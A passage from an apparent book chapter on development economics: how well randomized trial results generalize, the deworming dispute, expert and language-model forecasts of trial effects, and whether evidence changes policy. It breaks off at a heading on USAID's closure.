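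These figures changed between drafts. In slides for *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2019), the predicted direction was right 67 percent of the time and the typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. Only three combinations of programme and outcome reached 90 percent: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, the predictions were barely better than chance.

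Predicting the direction of an effect is a harsh test when the average effect is near zero. A programme that does almost nothing everywhere will have a slightly positive effect in about half of places and a slightly negative one in the rest. A prediction of its direction will be right about half the time, even though a forecast of "almost nothing" would have been accurate everywhere. Dividing the prediction error by the average effect has the same problem, because the ratio becomes very large as the average approaches zero. Microfinance looks unpredictable on both measures partly because its average effect is so small.

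Vivalt's preferred measure, τ², is the variance of true effects between places, and it avoids this problem. In a website post about the paper, she proposes using it to judge how a similar programme might do in another setting, which is what she means by generalizing. However, in the forum thread *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, she points out that τ² depends on the units and on the model, since a better model would explain more of the variation.

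In her slides, Vivalt attributes only 9 percent of the variation between studies to chance error, far below any of Meager's figures. Meager suggests that the difference may come from the studies without random assignment, each of which can be biased in its own way. Vivalt also grouped programmes more loosely than Meager did, so part of her variation comes from real differences in what was done. A government choosing a specific design would face less of that variation. In the published paper, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Vivalt also found that effects were smaller when governments ran the programmes, and that knowing a study's characteristics appreciably reduces the unexplained variation.

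### The deworming dispute

Intestinal worms infect hundreds of millions of children, and deworming pills cost well under a dollar per child per year. Because the pills are safe, schools can treat every child, which is cheaper than testing each one. Whether governments should fund this mass treatment has become the best-known policy question on which a trial and a review support opposite conclusions.

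In 2004 Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer published their deworming trial in western Kenya, which had helped to start the revival of experiments in the 1990s. They had divided 75 schools into three groups of 25, which began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Absence from school fell by about a quarter, or seven percentage points, at a cost of roughly $3.50 for each extra year of schooling. Test scores did not change. Worms spread through soil and water, and Miguel and Kremer reported that treatment also benefited untreated pupils, including those in nearby schools. If so, earlier trials that had randomized children within a school had underestimated the effect, since their comparison children were benefiting too.

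3ie later paid a team from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine to reanalyse the data, which Miguel and Kremer shared along with their code. The results came out in 2015 and set off a dispute that newspapers and blogs called the "worm wars". The team found several errors, the most important in the code that counted neighbouring schools. Correcting it removed the benefit to schools three to six kilometres away, and an estimate of the total benefit that still included those schools was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The gain in the treated schools remained after the corrections.

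Miguel and Kremer accepted the coding error. They replied that the data provided little information about schools so far away, and that a total limited to schools within three kilometres was about as large as the original one. The London team also reanalysed the trial as epidemiologists would, comparing the groups separately in each year. They found only weak evidence of better attendance this way, but strong evidence when they combined the years. They worried about missing data too. The economists objected that splitting a trial in two greatly reduces its power to detect an effect. I find the economists more persuasive on both points, but readers who trusted the 2004 article's claims about distant schools were misled for a decade.

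Cochrane's reviewers asked a broader question. Their review covered 45 trials in its 2015 edition and 51 in its 2019 edition, including one with over a million children. They concluded that treating all children does not appear to improve height, haemoglobin, cognition, school performance or survival. They called the evidence on attendance inconsistent and at risk of bias. A 2016 Campbell review also found little or no benefit.

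Kevin Croke, Miguel, Kremer and colleagues answered with their own meta-analysis in 2016. They included studies that Cochrane had left out and recovered missing standard errors from other published numbers, which gave them about twice as many trials that measured weight. They found that mass treatment added 0.13 kg on average, a statistically significant effect. Cochrane's 2015 estimate was 0.08 kg, with a range from about −0.1 to 0.3. The two results are compatible, but the Cochrane team described its small, imprecise estimate as little or no effect, while the economists described their small, more precise estimate as a benefit worth more than the pills cost.

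The economists' case depends much more on what happened later to the Kenyan pupils. Ten years on, men who had been treated earlier worked about 17 percent more hours, and women were about a quarter more likely to have attended secondary school. A 2021 paper that followed the pupils for 20 years found that those with two or three extra years of treatment spent 14 percent more and earned 13 percent more per hour, though with wide uncertainty. Cochrane's pooled results include none of these findings, because the comparison pupils had been treated by then and no other trial has earnings data to pool.

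Sceptics find it odd that deworming pills could raise earnings by a tenth or more when they hardly affect weight and have no effect on test scores. Supporters answer that even a small chance of such a gain justifies something so cheap. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, took a middle course by counting only about an eighth of the estimated long-run gain. This is partial pooling by judgement, because it moves a surprising result from one place most of the way back towards what similar programmes usually achieve.

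The dispute is also about whether the Kenyan results apply elsewhere. When the trial began, more than 90 percent of the pupils tested had worms, and floods had recently made infections worse. Where only one child in five is infected, four of every five children given mass treatment cannot benefit from it. Vivalt's slides offer some support for the idea that circumstances matter. Across nine studies of deworming and weight, one study characteristic explained about two-thirds of the real variation in results. However, she had chosen the characteristic that fitted best, and with only nine studies, at least one will usually fit well by chance.

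Both sides have kept their positions. The economists published an updated meta-analysis in 2024 that again found a gain in weight. The World Health Organization recommends mass treatment where at least 20 percent of children are infected, as it did before the dispute. More trials of weight are unlikely to change many minds, because the disagreement is mostly about earnings, and the evidence on earnings comes from one group of schools in one district. A second trial that followed its pupils into adulthood would be far more informative, but it would take 20 years.

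### What has to hold for a result to transfer

In 2018 the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out the general version of this problem. A trial can show that a programme worked, on average, for the people in it. They argued that expecting the same result elsewhere requires reasons to think that the programme would play the same causal role there, and that the other things it needs, which Cartwright calls support factors, would be present. For example, a lit match starts a fire only if there is oxygen and something to burn, so repeated trials in dry forests would not establish what matches do in wet ones.

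Her standard example is a nutrition project in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, which taught mothers how to feed young children and gave out extra food. Malnutrition fell. A similar project in Bangladesh had little effect. In many households there, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so the project was teaching the wrong people.

If researchers know the support factor and have measured it, they can adjust for it:

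average effect = (share with the factor × effect on them) + (share without it × effect on them)

Suppose that loans raise profit by $25 for households that already have a business and by nothing for the rest. Where 27 percent have a business, the average gain is 0.27 × 25, or about $7. Where 10 percent do, it is $2.50. But adjusting for the share of business owners works only if they respond similarly in both places, and Meager found that their responses differed greatly from one country to another. Some other factor must also matter, and seven trials are too few to identify it.

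Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur drew the more radical conclusion that a non-randomized study from a government's own country can be a better guide to policy than randomized trials from elsewhere. A government often has both. The local study may suffer from selection bias, and the foreign trials describe other people. For microcredit, migration and education, Pritchett and Sandefur found that the local estimates had a lower mean squared error. This advantage shrank as more foreign trials became available, but did not necessarily disappear.

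The invented enrolment programme shows why this can happen. If the minister relies on the average of the nine foreign trials, her typical error is √(16 + 1.67²), or 4.3 points. A local survey with a standard error of 1 is more accurate if its bias is under √(4.3² − 1²), or 4.2 points. If she has only one foreign trial, its country and hers can both differ from the average, so her typical error is √(16 + 16 + 9), or 6.4 points. The survey is then more accurate if its bias is under 6.3 points.

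Meager objects that Pritchett and Sandefur compared the raw estimates from each trial, and so counted chance error as real differences between countries. Partial pooling would have made the foreign evidence look better. Her objection weakens their result for microcredit, but their logic still holds, because local evidence is always better when true effects vary enough between countries (a large τ).

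A bigger difficulty, familiar from the flip chart study, is that the minister cannot know the bias of her local survey, whereas researchers can at least estimate τ from published results. The practical compromise is to run a small local trial where possible and combine it with the foreign trials, which pulls its result towards the average.

In 2017, Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster of J-PAL replied to the sceptics that policymakers should break a study's claim into parts and find the best evidence for each, rather than ask whether the whole study transfers. In rural Rajasthan, India, reliable monthly vaccination camps raised the share of fully immunized children from 6 percent to 18 percent, and adding a small gift of lentils at each visit raised it to 39 percent. A health ministry elsewhere can use local surveys to learn whether its clinics are open and whether parents accept vaccines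 but put off going. It can use trials from around the world to learn whether small rewards overcome procrastination. To learn whether its staff could deliver the lentils, it has to examine its own operations.

This sensible advice turns Deaton and Cartwright's list of support factors into a procedure. It also loses some of the trial's appeal, because someone has to judge which parts matter and whether the local facts are close enough. Two competent people could follow the same steps for the same country and disagree about whether the lentils would work there.

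## Expert predictions checked against trial results

Suppose two officials disagree about whether a gift of lentils would raise vaccination rates in their country. If both write down the effect they expect before a local trial, the result shows whose prediction was closer. A similar check in the Hyderabad microcredit trial showed that the lender had overestimated take-up by 62 percentage points.

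Economists rarely recorded predictions of trial results until the past decade. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) found 104 papers since 2015 in which people had forecast the results of a social science study, with more than 41,000 forecasters in total.

### Absolute error and the Brier score

Forecasts of an effect's size are usually scored by absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result in either direction. As an example, Evans and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers and randomly varied how much money was inside. Economists predicted what percentage of people would return the wallets.

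| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, % | 69 | 69 | 66 |
| Actual return rate, % | 39 | 57 | 66 |

Putting $13 in the wallet raised the return rate by 18 points, and $94 raised it by 27. The economists had predicted effects of 0 and −3, so their average absolute error was

(18 + 30) ÷ 2 = 24 points.

A naive forecast that money made no difference would have been off by (18 + 27) ÷ 2, or 22.5 points. The economists did slightly worse, with an error of 24 points, presumably because they expected larger sums to tempt people. Readers need the naive forecast to judge whether that error is good or bad.

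For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a trial will find a significant gain, people forecast a probability. The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is a perfect score. Suppose a forecaster gives four trials a 90, 80, 70 and 20 percent chance of finding a gain, and only the first and third find one. Her score is

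(0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 4 = 0.195.

The forecaster did a little better than someone who answers 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. A colleague who said 100 percent for the first three trials and 0 percent for the fourth would also score 0.25, although he was right three times out of four.

When errors are squared, forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a gain is 70 percent has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70 percent and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Her expected absolute error would be 0.42 if she reported 70 percent and 0.30 if she claimed to be certain.

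The original version of the score also adds the squared error on "no", which doubles every figure. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament used that version. The winning team called the best 2 percent of its volunteers each year "superforecasters", a term that economists later borrowed.

### Academics and a button-pressing task

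In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked academics to forecast the results of a large online experiment. Nearly 10,000 people, recruited on a website for small paid jobs, pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each person saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions offered extra pay per 100 points, while others offered a donation to charity or told people how well other participants had done.

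The 208 forecasters, who included behavioral economists and psychologists, saw the average score for three of the versions and predicted it for the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the full results until they had the academics' forecasts.

The academics' average forecast missed by 93 points, about 5 percent of a typical score. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and 96 percent of them did worse than the average forecast. Mistakes that differ from person to person cancel out in an average, while mistakes that everyone makes remain. If the two kinds are independent, the error of an average of n forecasts should be roughly

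√(93² + (169² − 93²) ÷ n)

or 112 points for five forecasts and 98 for twenty. DellaVigna and Pope measured 114 and 99. An agency that wants a forecast therefore gets most of the benefit by asking five people. But asking 200 would not have removed the largest shared mistake, which was over 200 points, on a version that paid very little.

Full professors' predictions were, if anything, less accurate than those of assistant professors, and the least-cited academics did best. Academics who had written about the idea behind a version, such as charitable giving, predicted its effect no better than those who had not. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better and PhD students to do worse.

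Business students and online workers made larger absolute errors than the academics, mostly because they consistently guessed too low, but they ranked the 15 versions about as well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the online workers' average forecast scored 0.95 and the academics' 0.83. A manager who only wanted the most effective version could therefore have asked the online workers.

Some of the low guesses may have come from the survey's sliders, which started towards the left. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, later tested such details using three studies that the *Journal of Development Economics* had accepted before their results were known. Most of the details made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range.

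A forecaster's accuracy on one question was the best predictor of their accuracy on another. DellaVigna and Pope used this accuracy, along with measures of effort and confidence, to select the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group beat the academics by 15 percent on forecasts that had not been used to select it.

Experts can also forecast whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that a new team repeating the study will get a similar result. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) summarizes four such projects. Surveys of researchers were right 66 percent of the time on average, and prediction markets, in which researchers trade bets on the outcome, were right 73 percent.

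### The Social Science Prediction Platform

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed collecting forecasts as a routine part of research. They expected this to make results easier to interpret, improve the design of experiments and reduce the bias against publishing null results. An effect of zero is informative, for example, if experts had predicted a gain of ten points. A recorded forecast also stops readers from claiming afterwards that they knew the result all along.

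The Social Science Prediction Platform opened in 2020. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other people, mostly academics, predict the study's results. The platform measures each error in standard deviations of the outcome, so errors in forecasting school attendance and crop yields can be averaged together. The *Journal of Development Economics* now encourages authors to post a study there when it accepts their design in advance.

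*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, and knowledge of the field again made no difference to accuracy.

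On the platform, people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. In the button-pressing study, more confident students and online workers were more accurate, though this relationship was weaker among academics. The platform's result covers far more subjects and is probably the better guide for choosing an adviser on a new programme.

If forecasters are usually too optimistic, researchers can correct their predictions. DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink each forecast towards a more realistic value and give more weight to people with good records. For example, if past effects had averaged half of what forecasters expected, a forecast of ten points would become five. This applies the idea of partial pooling to opinions. Researchers can use the corrected forecast to decide how large a trial must be, since a trial designed to detect ten points will often miss an effect of five.

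Evans and colleagues tested whether forecasts could help a ministry choose the more effective of two programmes. They took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome and checked how often the forecasts favoured the better one. Only some ways of combining the forecasts beat a random choice. The forecasts did worse here than the academics did when ranking the button-pressing instructions, and this result comes from a much wider range of studies.

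### Officials' beliefs before and after the evidence

Academics' forecasts are of limited use if officials believe something else. Ahrenshop and colleagues, in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked PhD students, academics and policy practitioners to predict the results of one field trial. The forecasters were far too optimistic, and telling some of them that a pilot had found no effect did little to change their forecasts.

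Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how people revise their beliefs. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or practitioners, such as the banks' operational staff.

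Each participant assigned probabilities to the effects that two hypothetical programmes, conditional cash transfers and school meals, might have on school enrolment, starting from a rate of 90 percent. They then saw invented results from two studies. One result was set at random to be two points better or two points worse than the participant had expected, and the studies came with wide confidence intervals, narrow ones or none. Participants then stated their beliefs again.

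Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence:

new belief = old belief + k × (result − old belief)

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of result)

Suppose an official expects school meals to raise enrolment by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study finds a rise of 5. If the study's standard error is 1, the weight k on its result is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and she should now expect 4.6 points. If the standard error is 4, k is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.2, and she should expect 3.4.

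Respondents revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and they did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. Vivalt and Coville estimate that the two biases together could lead people to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than they would under Bayes' rule. Respondents' ranges for the true effect were 31 percent too narrow. Researchers were not significantly less biased than policymakers.

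Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Their optimism was not clearly a mistake, because 36 published estimates for conditional cash transfers had averaged 4.4 points and the policymakers' expectations covered a similar range. But that average excludes estimates below zero or above ten, and leaving out the negative ones raises it. The policymakers' certainty is harder to defend, because many of them were too sure of one part of the range of published results, even though as a group they covered it fairly well.

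If people respond more to good news than to bad, a programme with many mixed studies can look better than one with few, because it has produced more good news. Officials might then favour whatever researchers have studied most. Showing people sample sizes instead of confidence intervals helped a little, because they then took more account of precision.

Only 31 percent of eligible people at the main workshops completed the survey, largely because interviewers had to fit it into the breaks. Everyone there had chosen to attend an event about impact evaluation, so officials with less interest in evidence may behave differently. Vivalt and Coville did not pay respondents for accurate answers, because they feared that policymakers would worry about giving a wrong one.

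Other officials also value evidence, but not always the features that trial economists prize. When Nakajima (2021) offered US state and local education officials a choice of studies, they preferred large ones from places like their own but had no preference for experiments over studies without random assignment. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials would pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs after learning them, though this may not lead them to change their programmes.

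### Forecasts of long-run results

An economist who predicts earnings in 20 years has to wait 20 years to score the prediction. Researchers can shorten the wait by estimating the late result from early ones, using the relationship between the two observed in other groups of people. For example, if a programme adds 0.3 years of schooling and each extra year raises earnings by 8 percent, the predicted gain in earnings is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 percent. Economists call a combination of early measures used in this way a surrogate index.

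The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang found that employment in the first year and a half of a job training experiment in California was a good predictor of the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The surrogate index method assumes that a programme affects the late outcome only through the early ones. The Kenyan deworming trial shows how this assumption can fail. An index built from test scores would have missed the later gain in earnings, while one built from attendance would have predicted some gain, and nobody could have known at the time which measure to trust. Trials with long follow-ups may also be a misleading sample, since researchers have more reason to return to programmes that looked promising.

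People can also make long-run forecasts directly. In 2025 Edward Miguel and colleagues used the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect predictions of long-run effects on cognitive performance, including effects on the next generation.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can make thousands of forecasts at little cost, but their training data may include the published results of the experiments they are forecasting. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided this problem by scoring models only on results released after their training data ended. She gave the models the trials' registrations and analysis plans and asked them to forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers, in standard deviations.

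The models did substantially better than a forecast of zero, and better than a forecast that each effect would equal the average in other papers. This is a stronger test than most human forecasters have faced, because it compares the models with two simple benchmarks and covers many results from real economics research. However, the 3,068 effects come from only 39 papers, about 79 per paper, and effects from the same trial tend to be correlated, so the evidence is closer in size to 39 independent cases than to 3,000.

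Another approach is to have a model imitate the participants. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), researchers built simulated versions of real people and ran them through five published experiments that the people also took. In one experiment, the human participants showed almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations). Simulations built from demographic facts and from survey answers produced significant effects of 0.23 and −0.16, respectively. Simulations based on long interviews showed no significant effect, consistent with the human result. A ministry that relied on the cheaper simulations could have funded a programme with almost no effect.

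### The limits of a forecasting record

Forecasters are scored on questions that someone chose to test in a trial. Researchers favour programmes that they can randomize, that a funder will pay for and whose effects are in doubt. A good record on such questions shows that a person can predict the effect of a reminder letter or a cash grant, but it is weak evidence about their views on exchange rates or trade reform.

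The effects in most trials are also small, so it is fairly safe to predict little change. That prediction can be very wrong for national policy, which has occasionally moved growth by several percentage points a year. The World Bank's 1983 growth forecast, one of the few comparable predictions that anyone has scored, was about three points too high.

DellaVigna and Pope point out that their task was artificial and that their forecasters spent only minutes on it. Experts might do better with weeks to think, or on questions where knowledge of institutions matters, such as health insurance. But the forecasters also saw three results from the same experiment before they began, an advantage that a government considering a national reform does not have.

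A track record also requires repeated predictions. The Social Science Prediction Platform ranks forecasters by absolute error only if they have made at least ten numerical predictions with known results, across at least five studies. An adviser on national reform may see only a few large reforms in a career, and usually nobody can say what would have happened without them.

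## Whether trial results changed policy

An unbiased trial and an accurate forecaster are of little use if officials ignore them. The economist Lant Pritchett, who with Justin Sandefur defended local studies against foreign trials, has given two reasons to expect that they will. He argues that organisations are often better off not knowing whether their programmes work, and that nobody ever tested the claim that trials lead to better policy.

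### The incentive to stay ignorant

Pritchett (2002), in *It pays to be ignorant*, tries to explain why governments rigorously evaluate so few of their programmes. He assumes that a new programme has supporters who want as much money for it as possible. In the blog Pie and Policy's (2009) summary of the model, these supporters have to win over a core of believers who need little convincing, a general public that needs more, and a few hard-headed economists who accept only a sound trial. The supporters can pay for such a trial or run a small pilot and publicize it.

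Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose the believers will give $10 million whatever happens, the public will give $50 million if it thinks the programme works, and the economists will give $20 million after a good trial result. A publicized pilot has a 60 percent chance of convincing the public and no chance of convincing the economists. A good trial result convinces both, and a bad one loses both. If p is the chance of a good result, the supporters can expect to raise

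publicity: 10 + 0.6 × 50 = $40 million

trial: 10 + p × (50 + 20) million

The trial raises more only if p is above 30/70, or about 43 percent. Supporters will therefore test a programme if they are confident in it and publicize it if they have doubts, so the programmes that most need a trial are the least likely to get one. If the public is not very generous and wants large benefits for its money, hardly any programme can expect to satisfy it in a trial, and nearly all supporters will choose publicity.

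Pritchett adds that supporters of different programmes have reason to keep quiet about one another's failures, because leaking a rival's bad result makes the public doubt aid in general, including their own programme.

Ruth Levine, who worked on evaluation policy at USAID, described similar incentives in Boston Review. Agencies reward staff for getting programmes running, and for a long time they judged performance mainly by the number of projects launched and the money spent. Managers often took money from evaluation budgets to pay for projects. Duflo and Kremer (2003) also gave political reasons for the scarcity of randomized evaluations.

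The growth in trials soon after Pritchett wrote seems to count against his model, unless funders who insist on trials came to control more money. Foundations and a USAID innovation fund did start to offer money on that condition. In the example, if the economists have $80 million to give instead of $20 million, a trial is worthwhile whenever p is above 30/130, or 23 percent. Supporters with serious doubts would still avoid trials, so the programmes that economists have tested may be better than the ones they haven't.

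### The untested case for trials

Pritchett made his other argument in *An Homage to the Randomistas*, a 2014 post for the Center for Global Development that he wrote after attending J-PAL's tenth anniversary celebrations. He called the movement "entirely faith-based". Trial economists had told donors that trials would produce better evidence and that better evidence would produce better policy. Pritchett wrote that they had good arguments for the first claim, but neither theory nor data to show that a lack of evidence was what held policy back.

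He gave three reasons for doubt. Countries at the top of the UN's Human Development Index, such as Norway and Australia, became prosperous without trials. Vietnam, also without trials, cut extreme poverty from over 40 percent of its people to 16.9 percent between 2002 and 2008. The United States had run large social experiments since the late 1960s, yet the economists promoting trials in poor countries never reported whether those 35 years of experiments had improved American policy.

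The examples of Norway and Vietnam show that a country can do without trials, which few people would deny, but not whether trials help a country that uses them. The American example is harder to answer, because economists who run trials could have looked at that record and apparently didn't.

The political economist Chris Blattman, who runs trials himself, conceded that his belief in them rested on faith, as any prediction about the future does. He expects the evidence to change what economists teach and how officials talk about policy over years or decades, rather than to make officials change course after reading a trial. As an example, he cited the shift in enthusiasm from microfinance to cash transfers. His expectation is plausible but hard to score, because no disappointing result in the first decade or two could count against it.

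Pritchett favours judging agencies by their performance rather than their spending. He told a blogger at Oxfam that this change was crucial, but that the emphasis on trials was an example of "thin accountability". Ogden (2020), in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*, summarizes Pritchett's view that government policy depends mostly on politics, history, budgets and staff capacity, and that outside research plays a small part.

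### Brazilian mayors and taxpayer letters

Hjort and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test the disputed claim that trial results change policy. In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors gathered in Brasília for a training convention. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several trials in which such letters had increased tax payment, and handed out a short summary.

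Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81 percent of them. In the comparison group, 31.7 percent were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the 95 percent range is

10.3 ± 1.96 × 5.3, or about 0 to 21 points.

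The 10.3-point figure is the estimated effect on mayors who attended because of the invitation. The effect of the invitation itself was roughly 4 points (0.38 × 10.3).

The mayors' tax officials reported an increase of about the same size, which makes it less likely that the mayors exaggerated to please the researchers. The session did not increase the use of discounts and other financial rewards for paying on time, so it probably did more than remind mayors that taxes matter. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

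The trial also used an easy case, because reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial and bring in money. Pritchett's claim that more evidence would not change practice looks too strong for a policy like this one, but the trial reveals little about policies that are expensive or take something away from voters.

### What American cities did with their own trials

The mayors heard about other people's trials, but DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied cities that had run their own. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit", on 73 trials of reworded letters and emails. Most were meant to get people to do things like pay a bill on time. From March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department involved to ask whether it still used the new wording.

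The cities adopted 27 percent of the changes tested in these trials, although the results should have been easy to act on. City staff helped to design the messages, lawyers had already approved them, and the nudge unit tested only changes that the city could plausibly keep.

| Trials | Share adopted, % |
|---|---|
| New wording did worse than the old message or no message | 25 |
| Did better, but not significantly | 25 |
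| Did significantly better | 30 |
| City already sent a similar message before the trial | 67 |
| Message was new | 12 |

Cities were almost as likely to keep wording that seemed to backfire as wording that clearly worked. They adopted 38 percent of the messages in the top third by effect size and 17 percent of those in the bottom third, so larger effects may have helped a little. But with only about 24 trials in each third, the 21-point gap has a standard error of roughly 13 points, so the data can't establish whether effect size mattered.

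Whether the city was already sending a message mattered far more. Academics and nudge unit staff had predicted a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. A city that already sends a water bill has someone responsible for sending it, and changing the wording takes an afternoon. If the trial created a new letter, nobody was responsible for sending it after the trial, and usually nobody did. The gap was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage can't explain it.

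The cities chose which messages to test, so something else about the new letters could explain part of the gap. But the gap persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. They also asked city employees what would most help get a successful message adopted. A decision by leaders to make it a priority ranked near the top, and stronger evidence ranked near the bottom.

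Adopting every effective message would have improved the outcomes by an estimated 2.7 percentage points on average, but the messages the cities did adopt improved them by 0.89. The gap can be explained without the fear of bad news that officials have in Pritchett's model, because these officials had good results and still did not adopt most of the messages that worked.

### Returns on USAID's innovation fund

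A funder can also consider adoption when choosing projects. Development Innovation Ventures, a USAID fund that Michael Kremer co-founded, ran a year-round grant competition, tested promising ideas and paid to expand the ones that worked. The Center for Global Development (2019) noted that all three of that year's Nobel laureates in economics had praised it.

Kremer and co-authors estimated the fund's return by dividing the benefits of the few projects that spread widely by the cost of the whole portfolio. For example, if a fund spent $20 million on 41 projects and four of them produced benefits worth $100 million, the return would be at least 5 to 1, even if the other 37 were worthless. The Center for Global Development reported an early estimate of 5 to 1 for the real fund, and by 2021 a talk at NYU Abu Dhabi, *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?*, gave a figure of at least 17 to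 1. According to DellaVigna and colleagues, an early version of the study followed 41 trials and calculated benefits for four innovations that had spread.

The method is sensible for a fund that expects most of its projects to fail. Its result is a lower bound only if the researchers valued the successful projects correctly, those projects would not have spread without the fund, and the other projects did no harm. Kremer, Gallant and colleagues (2022) disclose that Kremer was the fund's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer (2016) add that the fund had paid for research by Banerjee and Duflo.

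Kremer (2024), in *Economics and Innovation*, reports that 63 percent of the fund's innovations that had already been tested in a randomized trial reached more than a million people, compared with 12 percent of the others. If confident supporters are the ones who run trials, as in Pritchett's model, the tested ideas were probably better to begin with, so this gap doesn't show that trials help ideas spread. Ideas also spread more often if they were cheap per person and could be delivered through an existing business or government service, which fits what happened in the American cities.

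### Free bed nets

For years, the belief that poor people value only what they pay for shaped aid policy on mosquito nets, medicines and clinics. Pascaline Dupas encountered it when she and some friends started a charity that gave nets away. According to Ogden, critics told them that people would not value a free net and that free nets would ruin the market for sellers. Dupas decided to test whether the critics were right.

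According to the doctrine of charging for bed nets, a price should keep nets from people who won't use them and direct them to the people who need them most. A trial by Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas at Kenyan clinics for pregnant women, published in 2010, contradicted both predictions. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who had paid, and those who paid more were no sicker than the average patient. Raising the price from nothing to $0.60, which was less than Kenyan clinics were already charging, cut take-up by 60 percentage points. Dupas later found that households offered a cheap or free net were more willing to pay for another one a year later, contrary to the prediction that free nets spoil the market.

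Ogden reports that the debate about charging for goods such as bed nets has largely disappeared. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he chairs, relied on Cohen and Dupas's study and directed $100 million to free nets. He cites an estimate that nets have prevented 450 million cases of malaria, but most of those nets would have been distributed without the study.

It is uncertain how much the trial did to end the debate. The World Health Organization recommended free or heavily subsidized nets in August 2007, before the paper appeared, and Ogden points out that no randomized evidence shows that the study changed anyone's mind. Most likely, the trial settled an argument that supporters of free distribution were already winning, and gave GiveWell's donors and others like them a reason to pay for free nets. Even so, it had more influence than most trials have had. The doctrine was also unusually easy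 to test, because its supporters had predicted the effects of charging a price, and a clinic can change its prices quickly.

### Teaching at the Right Level

Pratham, an Indian education charity, developed a method for teaching children who have fallen behind. Teachers or volunteers give each child a short reading and arithmetic test, group the children by what they can do instead of by age, and teach each group at its own level for part of the day. Early trials with community volunteers found large gains in learning.

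Pratham and a team that included Banerjee and Duflo tried to get government schools to teach children in groups based on what they could already do rather than their grade. In Bihar and Uttarakhand, teachers liked the training but did not use the method. In Haryana, schools set aside an hour a day for it and supervisors supported the teachers, and language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's volunteers ran intensive camps inside the schools, and scores rose by 0.70 standard deviations.

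Noam Angrist and Rachael Meager found that reported effects of the method differ by a factor of about ten. Pritchett (2023) cites this spread as a reason to distrust recommendations that rely on an average effect. Angrist and Meager drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same data, because most of the variation came from how fully schools carried out the programme and whether volunteers or teachers delivered it. Results were similar from place to place after they accounted for both.

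Once a method is known to work, a ministry still has to find out whether its own schools will use it. In Zambia, a policy manager worked in the education ministry during the first year of a pilot. According to Results for America (2018), the manager helped officials budget for the programme, plan the training and set up monitoring. The manager's job was to overcome the kind of inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities. The programme later reached well over a thousand Zambian schools.

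J-PAL and Pratham both tested the method and promoted it, so its spread is evidence of what can happen when a determined organisation promotes a trial's results. Even in Bihar, in Pratham's home country of India, a published result alone had not been enough to get the method adopted.

### The closure of USAID

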